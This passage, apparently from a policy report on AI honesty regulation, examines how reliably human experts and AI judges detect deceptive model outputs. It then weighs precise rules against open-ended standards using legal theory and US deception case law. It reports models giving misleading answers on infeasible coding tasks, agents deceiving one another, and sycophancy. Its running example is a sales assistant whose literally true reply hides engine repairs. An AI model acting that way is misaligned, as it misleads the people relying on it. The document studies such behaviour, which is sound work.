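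Specialists agree much more. In *DECOR* (2026), two experts on AI deception used a detailed protocol to label 600 replies that DeepSeek-R1 wrote in scenarios from an existing deception test. Their kappa was 0.84 for the replies and 0.87 for the reasoning the model wrote before replying, but only 0.55 for replies in education scenarios. In *Lies We Can See* (2026), AI agents deceive one another through words and actions in simulated social situations. Two people coded 23 types of deceptive act, with a kappa of 0.79.

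In *SWE-DeceptionBench* (2026), a test of deception in software development, two researchers labelled 50 responses for active deception, meaning that the model recognised that a task was infeasible or its constraints conflicted but gave a misleading final answer. They agreed on 92% of the responses. How far this exceeds chance depends on how many responses each researcher called deceptive. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, would be 0.84 if each called half the responses deceptive, but about 0.56 if each called only five deceptive.

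The specialists had advantages over ordinary auditors. They had studied deception, they worked from written criteria, and in at least the first of these studies they saw the model's reasoning as well as its reply. The test scenarios also give a model a reason to deceive, so the judges know what to look for. The tests that Shi and colleagues surveyed focus on made-up content far more than on omission or misleading framing, so many of the replies that experts agree are "deceptive" may simply be false. The high kappas show that experts can apply a definition of deception consistently, but they are weaker evidence of agreement on replies like the inspection one, in which every word is true.

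### Training the judges

Judges agree more often after they discuss their disagreements. *On the Suitability of LLM-Driven Agents for Dark Pattern Audits* (2026) had annotators look for "dark patterns" (designs that manipulate users) on the websites of data brokers (companies that trade in personal information). Their agreement (kappa) was 0.52 on the first 20 brokers and rose to 0.74 on the next group, after they had discussed the cases on which they differed.

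Wilde and colleagues saw a smaller improvement when they revised their guidelines for classifying the sources that AI answers cite. Alpha rose from 0.74 to 0.82, and it was 0.83 for new experts who had not helped to write the guidelines. An audit needs outsiders to reach the same verdict, and people who train together may only be learning one another's habits. But alpha for whether a news outlet was under state control was 0.93 on the claims used to develop the guidelines and 0.69 among the new experts, although both estimates are imprecise.

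Careful judges who know a category well can still disagree about it if it is vague. For *Lighting Up or Dimming Down?* (2026), a study of AI writing assistants, the three researchers independently rated 24 outputs. Their Fleiss' kappa was 0.63 for "tone policing" but 0.11 for sycophancy, which most of them marked as present in nearly every output. Kappa can be low even when raters mostly agree if nearly all ratings fall in one category, which partly explains the low figure for sycophancy.

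### AI judges of deception

Like audits for falsity, audits for deception would rely heavily on AI judges. In some tests, these judges agree with people about as well as people agree with one another. The AI judge in *Lies We Can See* reached a kappa of 0.71 with human coders, compared with 0.79 between the coders. The best of three candidate judges in *SWE-DeceptionBench*, Kimi-K2.6, agreed with the final human labels 94% of the time. That figure is probably slightly high, because the researchers chose the judge using the same 100 responses on which they reported its accuracy.

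Agreement depends on what the judge has to find. *DarkBench* (2025) compared human labels of manipulative chatbot behaviour with those of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o. Agreement (kappa) was 0.90 to 0.98 for harmful content, but 0.42 to 0.56 for "sneaking", in which a chatbot alters the meaning of a text it was asked to reword, and 0.27 to 0.73 for sycophancy. Newer models may do better.

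The AI judge in *Machine Bullshit* matched the majority of human raters on 90% of replies for unverified claims (kappa 0.80) but only 70% for paltering (kappa 0.39). It matched them perfectly where at least 80% of the raters agreed, but an auditor least needs help with those cases. In *Confidently Deceptive*, the judge of deceptive responses scored better, with an F1 of 0.916. (F1 combines the share of a judge's flags that are right with the share of violations it catches, and 1 is perfect.) That judge saw the model's reasoning and the correct answer, which an outside auditor often lacks.

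Liang and colleagues then showed 300 new participants the AI judge's verdicts and reasoning and asked whether they agreed. On paltering, 92% of responses agreed, and a majority sided with the judge on all 30 replies. In the first study, where participants had not seen the judge's reasoning, a majority disagreed with the judge on nine of 30. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that the explanation probably anchored the new participants. An adjudicator who reads an AI judge's report before forming her own view may be influenced in the same way, and her agreement would then add little independent evidence.

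When an AI judge and human experts disagree, the AI judge is sometimes right. In *NewsBench*, senior fact-checkers reviewed more than 200 claims that the AI judge had called false and the experts had called true. They found that in 60% of cases the judge was right or the claim was seriously ambiguous. For example, the experts had accepted a claim that all restrictions on Iran's missile programme had expired, when some remained. The judge matched the experts more closely on neutrality (F1 score of 0.85) than on whether claims were true (0.69).

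The opposite error also occurs. In *LH-Deception* (2025), a human expert spent three hours reviewing an AI judge's verdicts on 16 rounds of a long task and disagreed with one. The system under test had cited a source for a measure, then proposed a threshold that was not in the source. The judge called this falsification, but the expert considered it harmless. One disagreement in 16 is compatible with a true disagreement rate of up to about 30%.

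EleutherAI, a research group that entered a lie-detection contest in July 2026, found that a judge's success could vary widely between test sets. The contest counted a statement as a lie if it contradicted what the model consistently said when under no pressure to lie. Detectors gave each transcript a score, and the organisers measured how often a lie scored higher than an honest reply, where 50% is guessing. The organisers' basic AI judge ranked the lie higher 95% to 97% of the time on one set and 53% to 61% on the other. Even on the easier set, its yes-or-no verdicts were right only about 82% of the time, with lies and honest replies weighted equally, because a verdict also requires a well-chosen cut-off score.

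EleutherAI raised the scores on the harder set to between 86% and 92% by splitting the judge's work into steps. But it points out that most of the contest's lies were claims a judge could check against facts. In long tasks, deception may come from omissions or slanted reporting with no clearly false statement, and EleutherAI considers this harder to label and detect. Its method also relies on the judge's knowledge to estimate the suspect model's knowledge, which may stop working when the suspect's knowledge exceeds the judge's.

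AI judges may also share a bias, since their developers train them on much of the same text. There is little direct evidence of how common this is when they judge misleadingness, but auditors could test for it with replies they already know to be misleading or not. If two judges each err on 13% of replies and their errors are unrelated, both will be wrong on about 1.7%. If both are wrong on 8%, they share most of their errors.

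### A study that would settle the question

A direct test would use several hundred replies to questions that records can answer, such as the buyer's question about engine trouble. Some replies would be plainly true, some false, and some true but misleading, with equal numbers of the last two. Researchers would give every judge the records. They would randomly assign each judge to decide either whether a reply is false or whether it would mislead an ordinary user, because judges who answered both questions might let one verdict influence the other.

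Both groups would need similarly detailed guidelines and the same amount of practice. Otherwise the study might only repeat the contrast between the experts in *DECOR* and the untrained participants in *Machine Bullshit*.

The researchers would also need an answer key for misleadingness, which they could build by measuring belief shifts in a separate panel of readers. They could then report how often the judges were right as well as how often they agreed. A second sample, taken from ordinary conversations, would show how much agreement falls when violations are rare.

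The study would have to be fairly large. With 300 claims, *NewsBench* had a range of 0.25 between the lowest and highest plausible values of alpha. Halving that range would take about 1,200 items for each question, so a small study could easily miss a modest difference in alpha between the two standards.

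## Precise rules, open-ended standards and the cost of enforcing each

Even if judges agreed about misleading replies as often as about false ones, verdicts on misleading replies might cost far more to reach. Legal scholars have long studied a similar choice. A lawmaker who wants safe roads can set a speed limit of 55 miles per hour. This is a rule, because drivers and police know in advance what it requires. The lawmaker can instead require drivers to go at a reasonable speed and let courts decide afterwards whether they did. Lawyers call this second kind of requirement a "standard". This report calls it an "open-ended standard" to distinguish it from the honesty standards proposed for AI.

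A ban on false statements resembles a speed limit, and a ban on deception resembles a duty to drive reasonably. The analogy is imperfect, but close enough that legal research on rules and standards can help decide when each honesty requirement is worth its cost.

### Paying in advance or paying per case

Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, distinguishes rules from open-ended standards by when a law gets its content. Lawmakers settle the content of a rule before people act, while adjudicators settle the content of an open-ended standard afterward. Rules therefore usually cost more to create. Open-ended standards usually cost more to use, both for people deciding what to do and for adjudicators judging what they did.

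Suppose a rule costs $1,000,000 to write, because lawmakers have to research the subject and anticipate disputes, and $1 to apply to each case. An open-ended standard costs $100,000 to write and $50 to apply, because somebody has to weigh the circumstances every time. These figures are invented, but the method works with any others. The two cost the same when the extra $900,000 spent on writing the rule equals the $49 it saves on each case:

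break-even number of cases = (1,000,000 − 100,000) / (50 − 1) ≈ 18,400

| Number of cases | Total cost of the rule | Total cost of the open-ended standard |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | $1,001,000 | $150,000 |
| 18,400 | $1,018,400 | $1,020,000 |
| 1,000,000 | $2,000,000 | $50,100,000 |

A case here is any occasion when someone has to work out what the law requires, and most never reach a court. A car dealer who asks a lawyer whether the sales assistant's replies are lawful is paying part of the $50. A regulator that counts only its own budget will overlook such costs and choose open-ended standards too often.

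How easily people can find out what the law requires also affects how they behave. Kaplow argues that when people can apply a rule to their plans more easily than an open-ended standard whose content is settled later, their conduct is more likely to reflect the rule. A dealer told to "report any recorded engine repair when a buyer asks about the engine" can configure the assistant that afternoon, while one told "do not mislead buyers" may guess wrongly or not bother to find out what that requires.

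### What rules miss and what they wrongly catch

The cost model assumes that both kinds of law reach the right verdict. Kennedy (1976), in *Form and Substance in Private Law Adjudication*, explains why a rule often will not. Suppose lawmakers set the age of legal majority at 21 to protect people too immature to make their own decisions. The rule is under-inclusive, because some people are still immature after 21, and over-inclusive, because some are mature before then. A judge could assess each person's maturity instead, but then nobody would know the verdict in advance, and the judge's prejudices could affect it.

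If the aim is to prevent deception, a ban on false statements has two faults. It allows the inspection reply, which is true but misleading, and it prohibits an assistant from giving a buyer the wrong paint code even when she has no interest in the colour.

The cost comparison should include mistakes like these. Suppose the rule lets through misleading truths that cost buyers an average of $60 per case. The open-ended standard stops most of them, but the ones it misses, together with penalties for innocent replies, still cost $15 per case. The total cost per case is then $61 under the rule and $65 under the open-ended standard, so the rule becomes cheaper only after 225,000 cases instead of 18,400. If the misleading truths cost buyers $70 per case, the open-ended standard is cheaper at any volume. Nobody has measured the corresponding figures for AI systems, and which option is cheaper depends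 more on them than on the cost of drafting.

### Notice, discretion and honest behaviour

Rules also have benefits that are hard to measure. Kennedy names two, restraint on officials and certainty for everyone else. An official applying a rule has little room to act on political bias, and people who know when the state will intervene can plan around it. In *The Rule of Law's Lack of Rules*, Bernstein (2025) criticizes the United States Supreme Court's reliance on flexible standards, arguing that they give judges considerable discretion and often produce inconsistent results, particularly in the lower courts.

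Precise rules limit officials' discretion and give developers certainty, and both benefits matter for AI. An official who can penalise a chatbot for leaving a "misleading impression" about an election has more power over political speech than one who can penalise it only for giving the wrong polling date. Certainty helps developers, who must turn a legal requirement into training data and tests before release. *Interrogating LLM design under a fair learning doctrine* (2025), which is about copyright and the training of language models, acknowledges that rules would give developers much-needed clarity but still favours open-ended standards, partly because rules can quickly become obsolete when technology changes. For example, a disclosure rule written for chatbots that answer in text might not cover an assistant that misleads buyers with a chart of carefully chosen dates.

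Uncertainty can also make people more honest. Kennedy notes that a seller who doesn't know exactly when a judge will treat silence as fraud may decide to be open, whereas a precise rule lets a dishonest seller stay just within it. He also gives three familiar counterarguments.

One reply is that vague laws also deter good behaviour. A developer who fears an open-ended ban on misleading people might train the assistant to say as little as possible about engines, leaving buyers worse informed. Another reply is that a severe but unpredictable penalty may deter less than a mild but nearly certain one.

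The remaining reply is that buyers have reason to inspect the goods if the law plainly offers them no protection, and fewer of them may lose money than if they relied on a remedy they might never get. The same argument supports banning only falsehoods by AI. Users would know that a system's statements were literally true but could still mislead, so they would learn to ask direct questions. Evans and colleagues rely on much the same behaviour when they suggest that users can follow up a suspicious answer.

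But Kennedy also reports the standard objection that many people never learn the rules. Clear, general rules can widen the gap between parties who constantly deal with the law and those without a lawyer or experience. A company whose assistant sells cars all day can learn exactly which sentences are lawful, but a person who buys a car every eight years will not.

Almendares and Gilbert (2021), in *Enforcement and Learning Under Rules and Standards*, examine what happens when a state doesn't enforce a law because enforcement is expensive. If the state ignores breaches of a rule, people get a fairly clear signal that it lacks the capacity to act, and they can break the law to some extent without consequence. If it ignores breaches of an open-ended standard, the signal is noisier, because the state may have judged the conduct acceptable. People may therefore keep complying with a standard that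 the state can't enforce.

This counts against the reply about unpredictable penalties, and which effect is stronger probably depends on what people assume about enforcement. A large AI developer is likely to notice a lack of enforcement sooner than a driver would, because its systems may produce thousands of borderline answers a day. If none of them ever leads to a complaint from the regulator, the developer has good evidence that nobody is checking.

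### How many cases an AI system creates

With the example's figures, volume seems to be the deciding factor. A chatbot that holds a million conversations a day passes 18,400 cases in under half an hour. Judging each of a day's conversations under the open-ended standard would cost about $50 million.

However, auditors don't have to judge every conversation. If the same assistant gives the same evasive reply to every buyer who asks about a repaired engine, one investigation can settle whether the reply misleads people. Human sellers, by contrast, each choose their own words.

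Suppose a regulator assesses 50 systems a year instead of individual conversations. Each assessment costs $5,000 under the rule and $50,000 under the open-ended standard, which requires panels of readers and a search through logs. With the same drafting costs as before, the rule costs $1.25 million in the first year and the open-ended standard $2.6 million. The rule is still cheaper, but by only $1.35 million. If the 50 systems have ten million users between them, the open-ended standard is worth the extra money if it prevents an average of 14 cents more harm per user than the rule does.

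That calculation depends on systems staying the same between assessments. If each developer released a new version every month and the regulator repeated the whole assessment each time, the 600 assessments a year would cost $4 million under the rule and $30.1 million under the open-ended standard. Auditors could reuse some of their earlier work, but an instruction from a single dealer can change an assistant's replies without a new version.

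Judging a system once also works poorly when it treats users differently. If an assistant tells an anxious first-time buyer something it would never tell a mechanic, each conversation is closer to a new case. And a finding about the whole system doesn't establish whether a particular buyer was misled, which she would need to show to get her money back.

### Automated judges

Software could also make the $50 assessment cheap. Casey and Niblett (2017), in *The Death of Rules and Standards*, predict that technology will remove the need to choose between rules and standards. Lawmakers would set a goal, and machines would translate it into a vast catalogue of simple commands, called "micro-directives", covering every possible scenario. Casey and Niblett expect these commands to bring the benefits of both forms without the drawbacks of either. A driver would no longer have to interpret "reasonable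 speed", because a machine would announce the lawful speed for that road, weather and moment.

An AI sales assistant could follow such commands more easily than a human driver. Before answering the question about the engine, it could query the regulator's software and receive the command "mention both repairs".

Law & Liberty's *Rules, Standards, and the Era of Computation* claims only that better legal search and prediction reduce the uncertainty that counts against open-ended standards. *Large Language Models as Fiduciaries* (2023) goes further and argues that the usual order of costs is reversed for AI. People find open-ended standards costly because they can't be sure how their actions will later be judged. On this view, an AI system that has learned such a standard doesn't need a court to settle its meaning. The paper also considers rules too brittle to specify AI agents' goals.

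This may well hold for compliance, since a developer could train one model on many examples of misleading replies and use it everywhere. It applies less to enforcement, because an outside checker still has to find out whether the model learned not to mislead, and the developer's confidence is not evidence that it did.

Lower costs also don't necessarily favour the open-ended standard, because software makes rules cheaper to apply too. If an AI judge cuts the cost of an open-ended assessment to $1.50 while the rule still costs $1, the break-even point rises to 1.8 million cases. If software cuts the two costs to 5 cents and 1 cent, it rises to 22.5 million, and a system with a million conversations a day reaches that in just over three weeks. But at those prices the total bills are small, and wrong verdicts matter much more than the cost of assessment.

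Some evidence shows how AI models go wrong when they judge case by case, though it comes from criminal law. In *JusticeAxis*, Tu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave models the evidence, statutes and precedents from 128 real criminal cases. Lawyers had prepared three judgments for each case: the court's actual decision, one that applied the statute rigidly whatever the circumstances, and one that argued from legal grounds the record did not support. The researchers recorded which of the three each model's outcome most resembled.

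| Models | Judgments produced | Closest to the court's | Closest to the rigid one | Closest to the unsupported one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four commercial models | 512 | 459 | 39 | 14 |
| Three open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download | 384 | 199 | 60 | 125 |

These totals combine models of very different quality. GPT-5.6 came closest to the court in 120 of the 128 cases, while Google's Gemma 4 31B did so in only 44. The commercial models' errors tended towards the rigid judgment, but Gemini 3.8 Flash made so few errors that its tendency could be due to chance.

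If the same tendency carried over to honesty, a commercial model asked whether a reply was misleading might judge only whether the words were true. Tu and colleagues did not test this. Their models also had relevant law and comparable cases that lawyers had already assembled, whereas a judge of chatbot replies would have no large body of decided cases to learn from. The court decisions were public, so a model might have been trained on some of them, although the researchers hid the outcomes and disguised the participants' names.

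Consistency is a separate problem. Fogliato and colleagues found that the pass rate in a deception audit can depend on which model does the judging. A regulator could choose one judge and publish it so that developers could test replies in advance. The open-ended standard would then give developers nearly as much notice as a rule, but they would be complying with that model's judgments, including its mistakes.

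The strongest objection to micro-directives is that somebody still has to state the goal exactly. Before the regulator's software can tell the assistant whether to mention the repairs, somebody must decide whether the assistant owes the buyer a full answer or only a duty not to leave her worse informed than silence would. Judges can settle such questions one dispute at a time, but software that issues commands for every scenario requires the answer at the start. Automation can therefore force people to make the hardest decision earlier, and the decision is no easier.

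Some scholars doubt that algorithms should take over these judgments. *The Reasonable Person Standard for AI* (2024), by machine-learning researchers, expresses scepticism about predicting personalised legal thresholds and warns of the dangers of letting algorithms decide guilt. Weber, in *Will the "Legal Singularity" Hollow Out Law's Normative Core?*, examines what the legal system might lose if technology made law perfectly predictable.

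### Why the match is imperfect

A literal-truth standard is less rule-like than it looks. Kennedy describes the clearest rules as those that tell an official to respond in a fixed way to a list of easily distinguishable facts. Whether a car passed an inspection in March is such a fact, but whether most states doubt the legitimacy of the UN Security Council is harder to settle, and experienced fact-checkers disagreed about how strictly to judge that claim. Antitrust lawyers have similarly disagreed about the word "competition", which some thought precise enough to give predictable answers and others considered only a standard.

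Evans and colleagues' version, a ban on negligent falsehoods, is partly open-ended by design, because "negligent" works like "due care", one of Kennedy's examples of a standard. They propose comparing a statement's accuracy scores with a fixed threshold, which makes the ban more like a rule, especially if enforcers publish the benchmark systems so that developers can run them before release. But human evaluators still score statements case by case, and the required accuracy rises as the benchmark systems improve.

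Lawmakers can also write parts of a non-deception standard as rules. For example, a rule might require an AI system to disclose a product's past fault if a user asks about that kind of fault and records available to the system list one. A checker needs the question, the reply and the records, and doesn't have to find out what the buyer inferred or what the system was aiming at. The inspection reply breaks this rule even though it is literally true.

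According to Kennedy, late nineteenth-century legal thinkers thought a person's subjective intent was too uncertain a basis for a rule, and they wanted laws that depended on it to depend on outward facts instead. Evans and colleagues similarly leave intention out of their definition of a violation.

A disclosure rule still doesn't help a buyer who never asks, and it may force the assistant to report a replaced spark plug to someone who only wants to know whether the engine is sound. Covering more situations takes more rules, and Kennedy points out that having many narrow rules creates disputes about which one applies. If engine faults and electrical faults come under different rules, it may be unclear which one covers a faulty ignition sensor.

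The cost model can help decide which of these narrow rules are worth writing. Suppose an open-ended ban on deception already exists and costs $50 per case to apply. A disclosure rule that costs $50,000 to write and $1 per case to apply saves $49 on each case it settles, so it pays for itself after about 1,020 cases. Questions about engine trouble would reach that number quickly, while questions about the history of a vintage tractor might never reach it.

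Kaplow emphasises that a requirement's level of detail is separate from when its content is decided. Three hundred detailed disclosure duties would still be rules, because lawmakers would have settled them in advance. "Do not state falsehoods" is short and simple, yet on contested subjects adjudicators would have to decide what it requires after the statement was made.

Open-ended standards can also turn into rules over time. Kennedy describes how courts applying a broad standard accumulate narrow rulings tied to particular facts. A regulator could do this deliberately by publishing each verdict on a misleading reply so that developers can treat it as a rule. Evans and colleagues would probably object, since they don't want adjudicators to rely on precedent. *Rules Against Rulification* (Coenen 2014) examines a comparable policy in American courts, where some Supreme Court doctrines stop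 lower courts from turning the Court's standards into rules. Coenen finds such doctrines useful in some circumstances but generally recommends using them sparingly. They shut lower courts out of lawmaking, which makes it harder for the Supreme Court to refine its own standards.

### Which norm suits which statements

Some AI statements are better governed by a rule and others by an open-ended standard. A rule works better when the same situation recurs often, lawmakers can describe it in advance, a checker can easily confirm the facts, and the rule's mistakes do little damage. A standard works better when situations vary, the conduct is new, or a rule would miss a great deal of harm, as long as enforcers can judge many users' conversations together and reach consistent verdicts.

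| What the AI system does | Form that the cost model favours | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| States an inspection date, price or dosage | A rule against getting it wrong | Records settle a very common kind of claim cheaply |
| Answers a direct question about a recorded defect | A rule requiring disclosure | The question recurs, and checkers don't need to study the buyer |
| Adapts its emphasis to one user's fears over a long conversation | An open-ended standard, applied to many conversations at once | Lawmakers can't list the possible replies in advance |
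| Uses a sales technique that nobody foresaw | An open-ended standard until the technique becomes common | There is nothing specific to prohibit yet |
| Makes a confident claim on a disputed question of policy | Neither has a clear advantage | "False" itself calls for case-by-case judgment |

A literal-truth standard works worst on disputed questions, because adjudicators would have as much discretion as under an open-ended standard while the public believed they were applying a rule. Limiting the ban to severe falsehoods, as Evans and colleagues would, brings it closer to a precise rule but leaves more false statements unpunished.

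## How courts and regulators treat false and misleading statements

Courts and regulators already act against people and companies for both false statements and true statements that mislead. Some American criminal statutes punish only false statements, so defendants can avoid conviction by showing that what they said was true. Advertising, consumer and securities law also cover misleading statements that are true, and court decisions in those fields show what judges have accepted as proof that such a statement was misleading.

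### Literal truth as a defence

Samuel Bronston ran a film company with bank accounts across Europe. At a bankruptcy hearing in 1966, a lawyer asked him under oath whether he had any Swiss bank accounts, and he said no. The lawyer then asked whether he ever had. Bronston replied that the company had had an account in Zurich for about six months. Both answers were true, but Bronston had also kept a personal account in Geneva for nearly five years, until 1964, and had written cheques on it. Like the car assistant, he answered a question about one thing with a true statement about a related one, which suggested that there was nothing else to report.

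In *Bronston v. United States* (1973), the Supreme Court unanimously reversed Samuel Bronston's perjury conviction. An appeals court had upheld the jury's verdict, holding that a half-truth can be "a lie by negative implication" if a witness intentionally gives it in place of a proper answer. But the perjury statute punishes a witness who states something he does not believe, and Bronston believed everything he stated. The justices accepted that people might draw a false inference from his answer in casual conversation, but held that the statute does not cover what a witness merely implies.

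They also gave practical reasons. The lawyer could have exposed the evasion with one more question, and an answer that doesn't fit the question should alert him to ask it. Honest witnesses often give answers that miss the point because they are nervous or have misunderstood, and some would be afraid to testify if juries could convict on a guess about who meant to mislead. Accordingly, the Department of Justice's *Perjury Cases*, part of its guidance for prosecutors, says the issue is whether the witness believed the answer, not whether the witness intended to mislead.

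Even so, literal truth in court depends partly on the question. The trial judge had given the jury the example of a man who enters a shop 50 times in a day and, when asked how many times he went in, says five. The justices doubted that this was even technically true, because it answers the question with the wrong number. On that reasoning, an assistant states a falsehood if it says "one" when a buyer asks how many engine repairs a car has had and the history lists two. The inspection reply is not a falsehood on that reasoning, because it doesn't answer the question.

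Bronston's case is weaker support for a literal-truth standard for AI than it first appears. The justices relied on the questioner being a trained examiner whose job was to notice evasions. In a footnote, they distinguished fraud, where the law goes much further in punishing false impressions created with true statements, because the fraudster usually chooses and arranges the facts. A car buyer who consults a chatbot picks the topic, but the chatbot holds the records and picks the facts, so the buyer's position is closer to that of a fraud victim than to that of a cross-examining lawyer. The buyer can ask follow-up questions but is not trained to spot evasions.

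The court returned to the subject in the case of Patrick Thompson, who borrowed $110,000 from a Chicago bank in 2011, $20,000 in 2013 and $89,000 in 2014. After the bank failed, he disputed his bill and told the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation that he had borrowed $110,000. Prosecutors charged him under a statute against knowingly making "any false statement" to influence the agency. The appeals court upheld his conviction because he had implied that he owed no more than $110,000.

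In *Thompson v. United States* (2025), the Supreme Court unanimously held that a federal law against false statements does not cover statements that are misleading but not false. Chief Justice John Roberts reasoned that some misleading statements are true and that Congress had used only the word "false" in the statute. The Court left the lower court to decide whether Thompson's statement was false, according to the ABA Journal's *Merely misleading statements aren't illegal under false statements law, Supreme Court says*.

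That open question matters for auditors. In a dispute about a total, "I borrowed $110,000" can mean that the total was $110,000, which is false if the speaker borrowed more. Justice Samuel Alito stressed the role of context in a separate opinion, and Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson discussed the instructions the jury had received, according to Wiggin and Dana's *Supreme Court Update* (2025), a law firm's summary. Even if prosecutors cannot punish an implication, they can still argue that, in context, it was what the speaker said. An AI developer with a literal-truth defence would face the same argument.

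### Meaning, purpose and effect

In *Meaning, Purpose, and Cause in the Law of Deception* (2012), Gregory Klass, a law professor at Georgetown University, sorts laws on deception into three types. Some depend on the meaning of what a person communicated, some on the person's purpose, and some on the communication's actual or probable effect on what people believe. An auditor who can rely on one of these may not need evidence of the others.

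Under the Lanham Act, which American companies use to sue competitors over advertising, courts sometimes judge an advertisement by its meaning and sometimes by its effect on consumers. If an advertisement is literally false, a court can stop it without any evidence of how consumers reacted. *Coca-Cola v. Tropicana* (1982) concerned a television commercial in which an athlete squeezed an orange and poured the juice straight into a Tropicana carton. Tropicana actually heated its juice, and sometimes froze it, before packing it. The judges found the commercial false just by comparing it with how Tropicana processed its juice.

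If an advertisement is true but misleading, a competitor that sues normally has to prove what consumers took from it, usually with a survey. In *Johnson & Johnson–Merck v. SmithKline Beecham* (1992), the maker of the antacid Mylanta complained that commercials truthfully calling Tums aluminium-free implied that aluminium in antacids was dangerous. It argued that the commercials exploited a fear many viewers already had, but its survey did not persuade the courts, and it lost. The appeals court said that a judge's own reaction to an advertisement cannot settle whether it misleads.

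Several courts also treat an implication as literally false if the audience would recognise it as readily as an explicit claim. In *Time Warner Cable v. DirecTV* (2007), DirecTV's commercials suggested that viewers could not get the best picture on a big-screen television without its service, although cable offered high-definition pictures just as good. The appeals court found this probably false without needing a survey. This rule does not apply if the words have more than one reasonable reading. The inspection reply probably has two, "the engine has been fine" and "I would rather not say", so a court applying this test would probably ask for a survey.

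A good survey has a control group. Suppose 200 people watch an advertisement, and 45% hold the false belief afterward. Another 200 watch a version without the disputed claim, and 25% hold the same belief. The net effect is 20 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 11 to 29. Because the net effect depends on the control version, lawyers for the two sides argue over it.

Courts have no single cut-off for how many people a statement must mislead. In *Novartis v. Johnson & Johnson–Merck* (2002), an appeals court accepted a survey in which 15% of respondents were misled. In *Mead Johnson v. Abbott Laboratories* (2000), Abbott's baby formula carried the claim "1st Choice of Doctors", and more doctors did prefer it than any competing brand. Mead Johnson's survey found that many consumers thought the claim meant a majority of doctors, but the appeals court refused to let the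 survey replace the ordinary meaning of the words.

Courts sometimes accept evidence that a company meant to deceive consumers in place of evidence that it did. In *U-Haul v. Jartran* (1986), the court presumed that consumers had been deceived because Jartran had spent heavily on a deliberate attempt to deceive them. For an AI system, the equivalent evidence would be an instruction or training record that shows what the developer was trying to achieve.

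### Regulators who can read an advertisement for themselves

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main American consumer protection agency, does not always need a survey to find a practice deceptive. Under its 1983 policy statement, a practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a consumer acting reasonably in the circumstances about something material, meaning likely to affect her choices. The agency doesn't have to prove intent or, as the advocacy group Free Press (2026) points out, show that anyone was actually deceived. Half-truths count, and misleading a "significant minority" of consumers can be enough, according to the National Law Review's *Caught in the Middle* (2026).

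The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) may rely on its own reading of an advertisement if an implied claim is reasonably clear from the advertisement itself. Bilal Sayyed, a former FTC official, explains in *Comment of Bilal Sayyed on the Federal Trade Commission's Proposed Policy Statement* (2026) that the agency otherwise needs outside evidence, such as surveys, consumer testimony or copy tests, in which people view an advertisement and report what message they took from it.

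The FTC can decide for itself what an advertisement implies, as it did with Kraft's 1980s advertisements for processed cheese. Kraft advertised that it made each slice from five ounces of milk, which was true, but about 30% of the calcium was lost in processing. The FTC concluded that the advertisements implied a slice had as much calcium as the milk, and an appeals court upheld the decision in 1992 even though the agency had no survey to support that reading. A rival company suing under the Lanham Act might have had to commission a survey to prove the same implication.

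Unclear claims take more work to judge. ECM BioFilms claimed that its additive made plastic biodegradable, and the FTC had to decide how quickly consumers expect biodegradable plastic to break down. Both sides presented survey experts. The agency's administrative judge and its commissioners disagreed about what the word implied, and in 2017 an appeals court accepted the commissioners' conclusion and called surveys a valid form of evidence.

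### Half-truths and silence

The effect of the inspection reply is hard to measure because it depends on the choice of baseline, a choice that securities law has settled for its own purposes. Rule 10b-5(b) prohibits untrue statements of material fact and the omission of facts needed to keep a company's statements from misleading investors. In *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners* (2024), the company's subsidiary stored heavy fuel oil, a business threatened by a coming international limit on sulphur in shipping fuel. Macquarie did not discuss the limit in its public filings. Its share price fell by about 41% when it later announced a drop in the amount of storage customers had contracted for.

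An investor argued that Macquarie broke this part of the rule simply by staying silent about a fact that regulations required it to disclose. The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed, holding that a "pure omission", where a speaker says nothing, does not break it, but a half-truth can. Justice Sonia Sotomayor compared the first to a child not telling his parents that he ate a whole cake, and the second to the child telling them that he had dessert.

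For the car assistant, this would make a refusal lawful and the inspection reply suspect. A test that uses silence as its baseline gives the same result. But the justices said that silence is a pure omission only where the circumstances give it no particular meaning, so an assistant that declines to discuss engines only when the history is bad might lose that protection.

American law therefore demands quite different evidence depending on who is suing and why.

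| Law | True but misleading statements | Evidence about the audience | Evidence about the speaker | Who can bring a case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perjury | Lawful | None | The speaker did not believe the statement | Prosecutors |
| False statements to influence the deposit insurer | Lawful | None | The speaker knew that it was false and meant to influence the agency | Prosecutors |
| Lanham Act | Unlawful | Usually a survey, unless the implication is unmistakable | None, though proof of deliberate deception may replace the survey | Commercial competitors |
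| FTC Act | Unlawful | The agency's own reading if the claim is clear, otherwise outside evidence | None | The FTC |
| Securities Rule 10b-5(b) | Unlawful if a half-truth | The omitted fact would matter to a reasonable investor | Intent or recklessness | The securities regulator, and investors who traded |

The severity of the penalty explains only part of this pattern. The justices called a perjury prosecution a "drastic sanction" for an evasive answer, but criminal fraud law also carries the threat of prison, and it covers half-truths. Who controls the information seems to matter at least as much, which favours a wider standard for chatbots.

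### The European Union's ban on deceptive techniques

Since February 2025, Article 5 of the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques "with the objective, or the effect," of materially distorting people's behaviour. In Klass's terms, an enforcer can prove either purpose or effect. According to an accompanying recital, the provider need not have intended the harm.

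The rest of the article narrows the ban. The technique must appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision, lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to. Financial losses qualify only if they are sufficiently important. In the car buyer's case, an enforcer would have to meet the burden of proof that led Evans and colleagues to reject a harm test, and show that overpaying for one car was a significant harm.

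Requiring extra proof makes more sense here because the most serious violations carry fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover. But the ban would not cover everyday evasion, and it would leave most misleading replies to ordinary consumer law, including the EU's rules on unfair commercial practices.

### The FTC's proposal on AI accuracy

The FTC's *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), proposed on 1 July, would apply the agency's deception test to the way companies design AI systems. It follows an executive order that President Trump signed in December 2025, aimed at state laws that might require companies to alter truthful AI outputs. The commissioners voted 2–0 to publish the proposal, and comments closed on 31 July. At the end of September, *The Federal Trade Commission's Current Approach to AI Regulation*, by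 the attorney DiResta, still described it as proposed. A final version would explain how the agency reads existing law but would not itself create new obligations.

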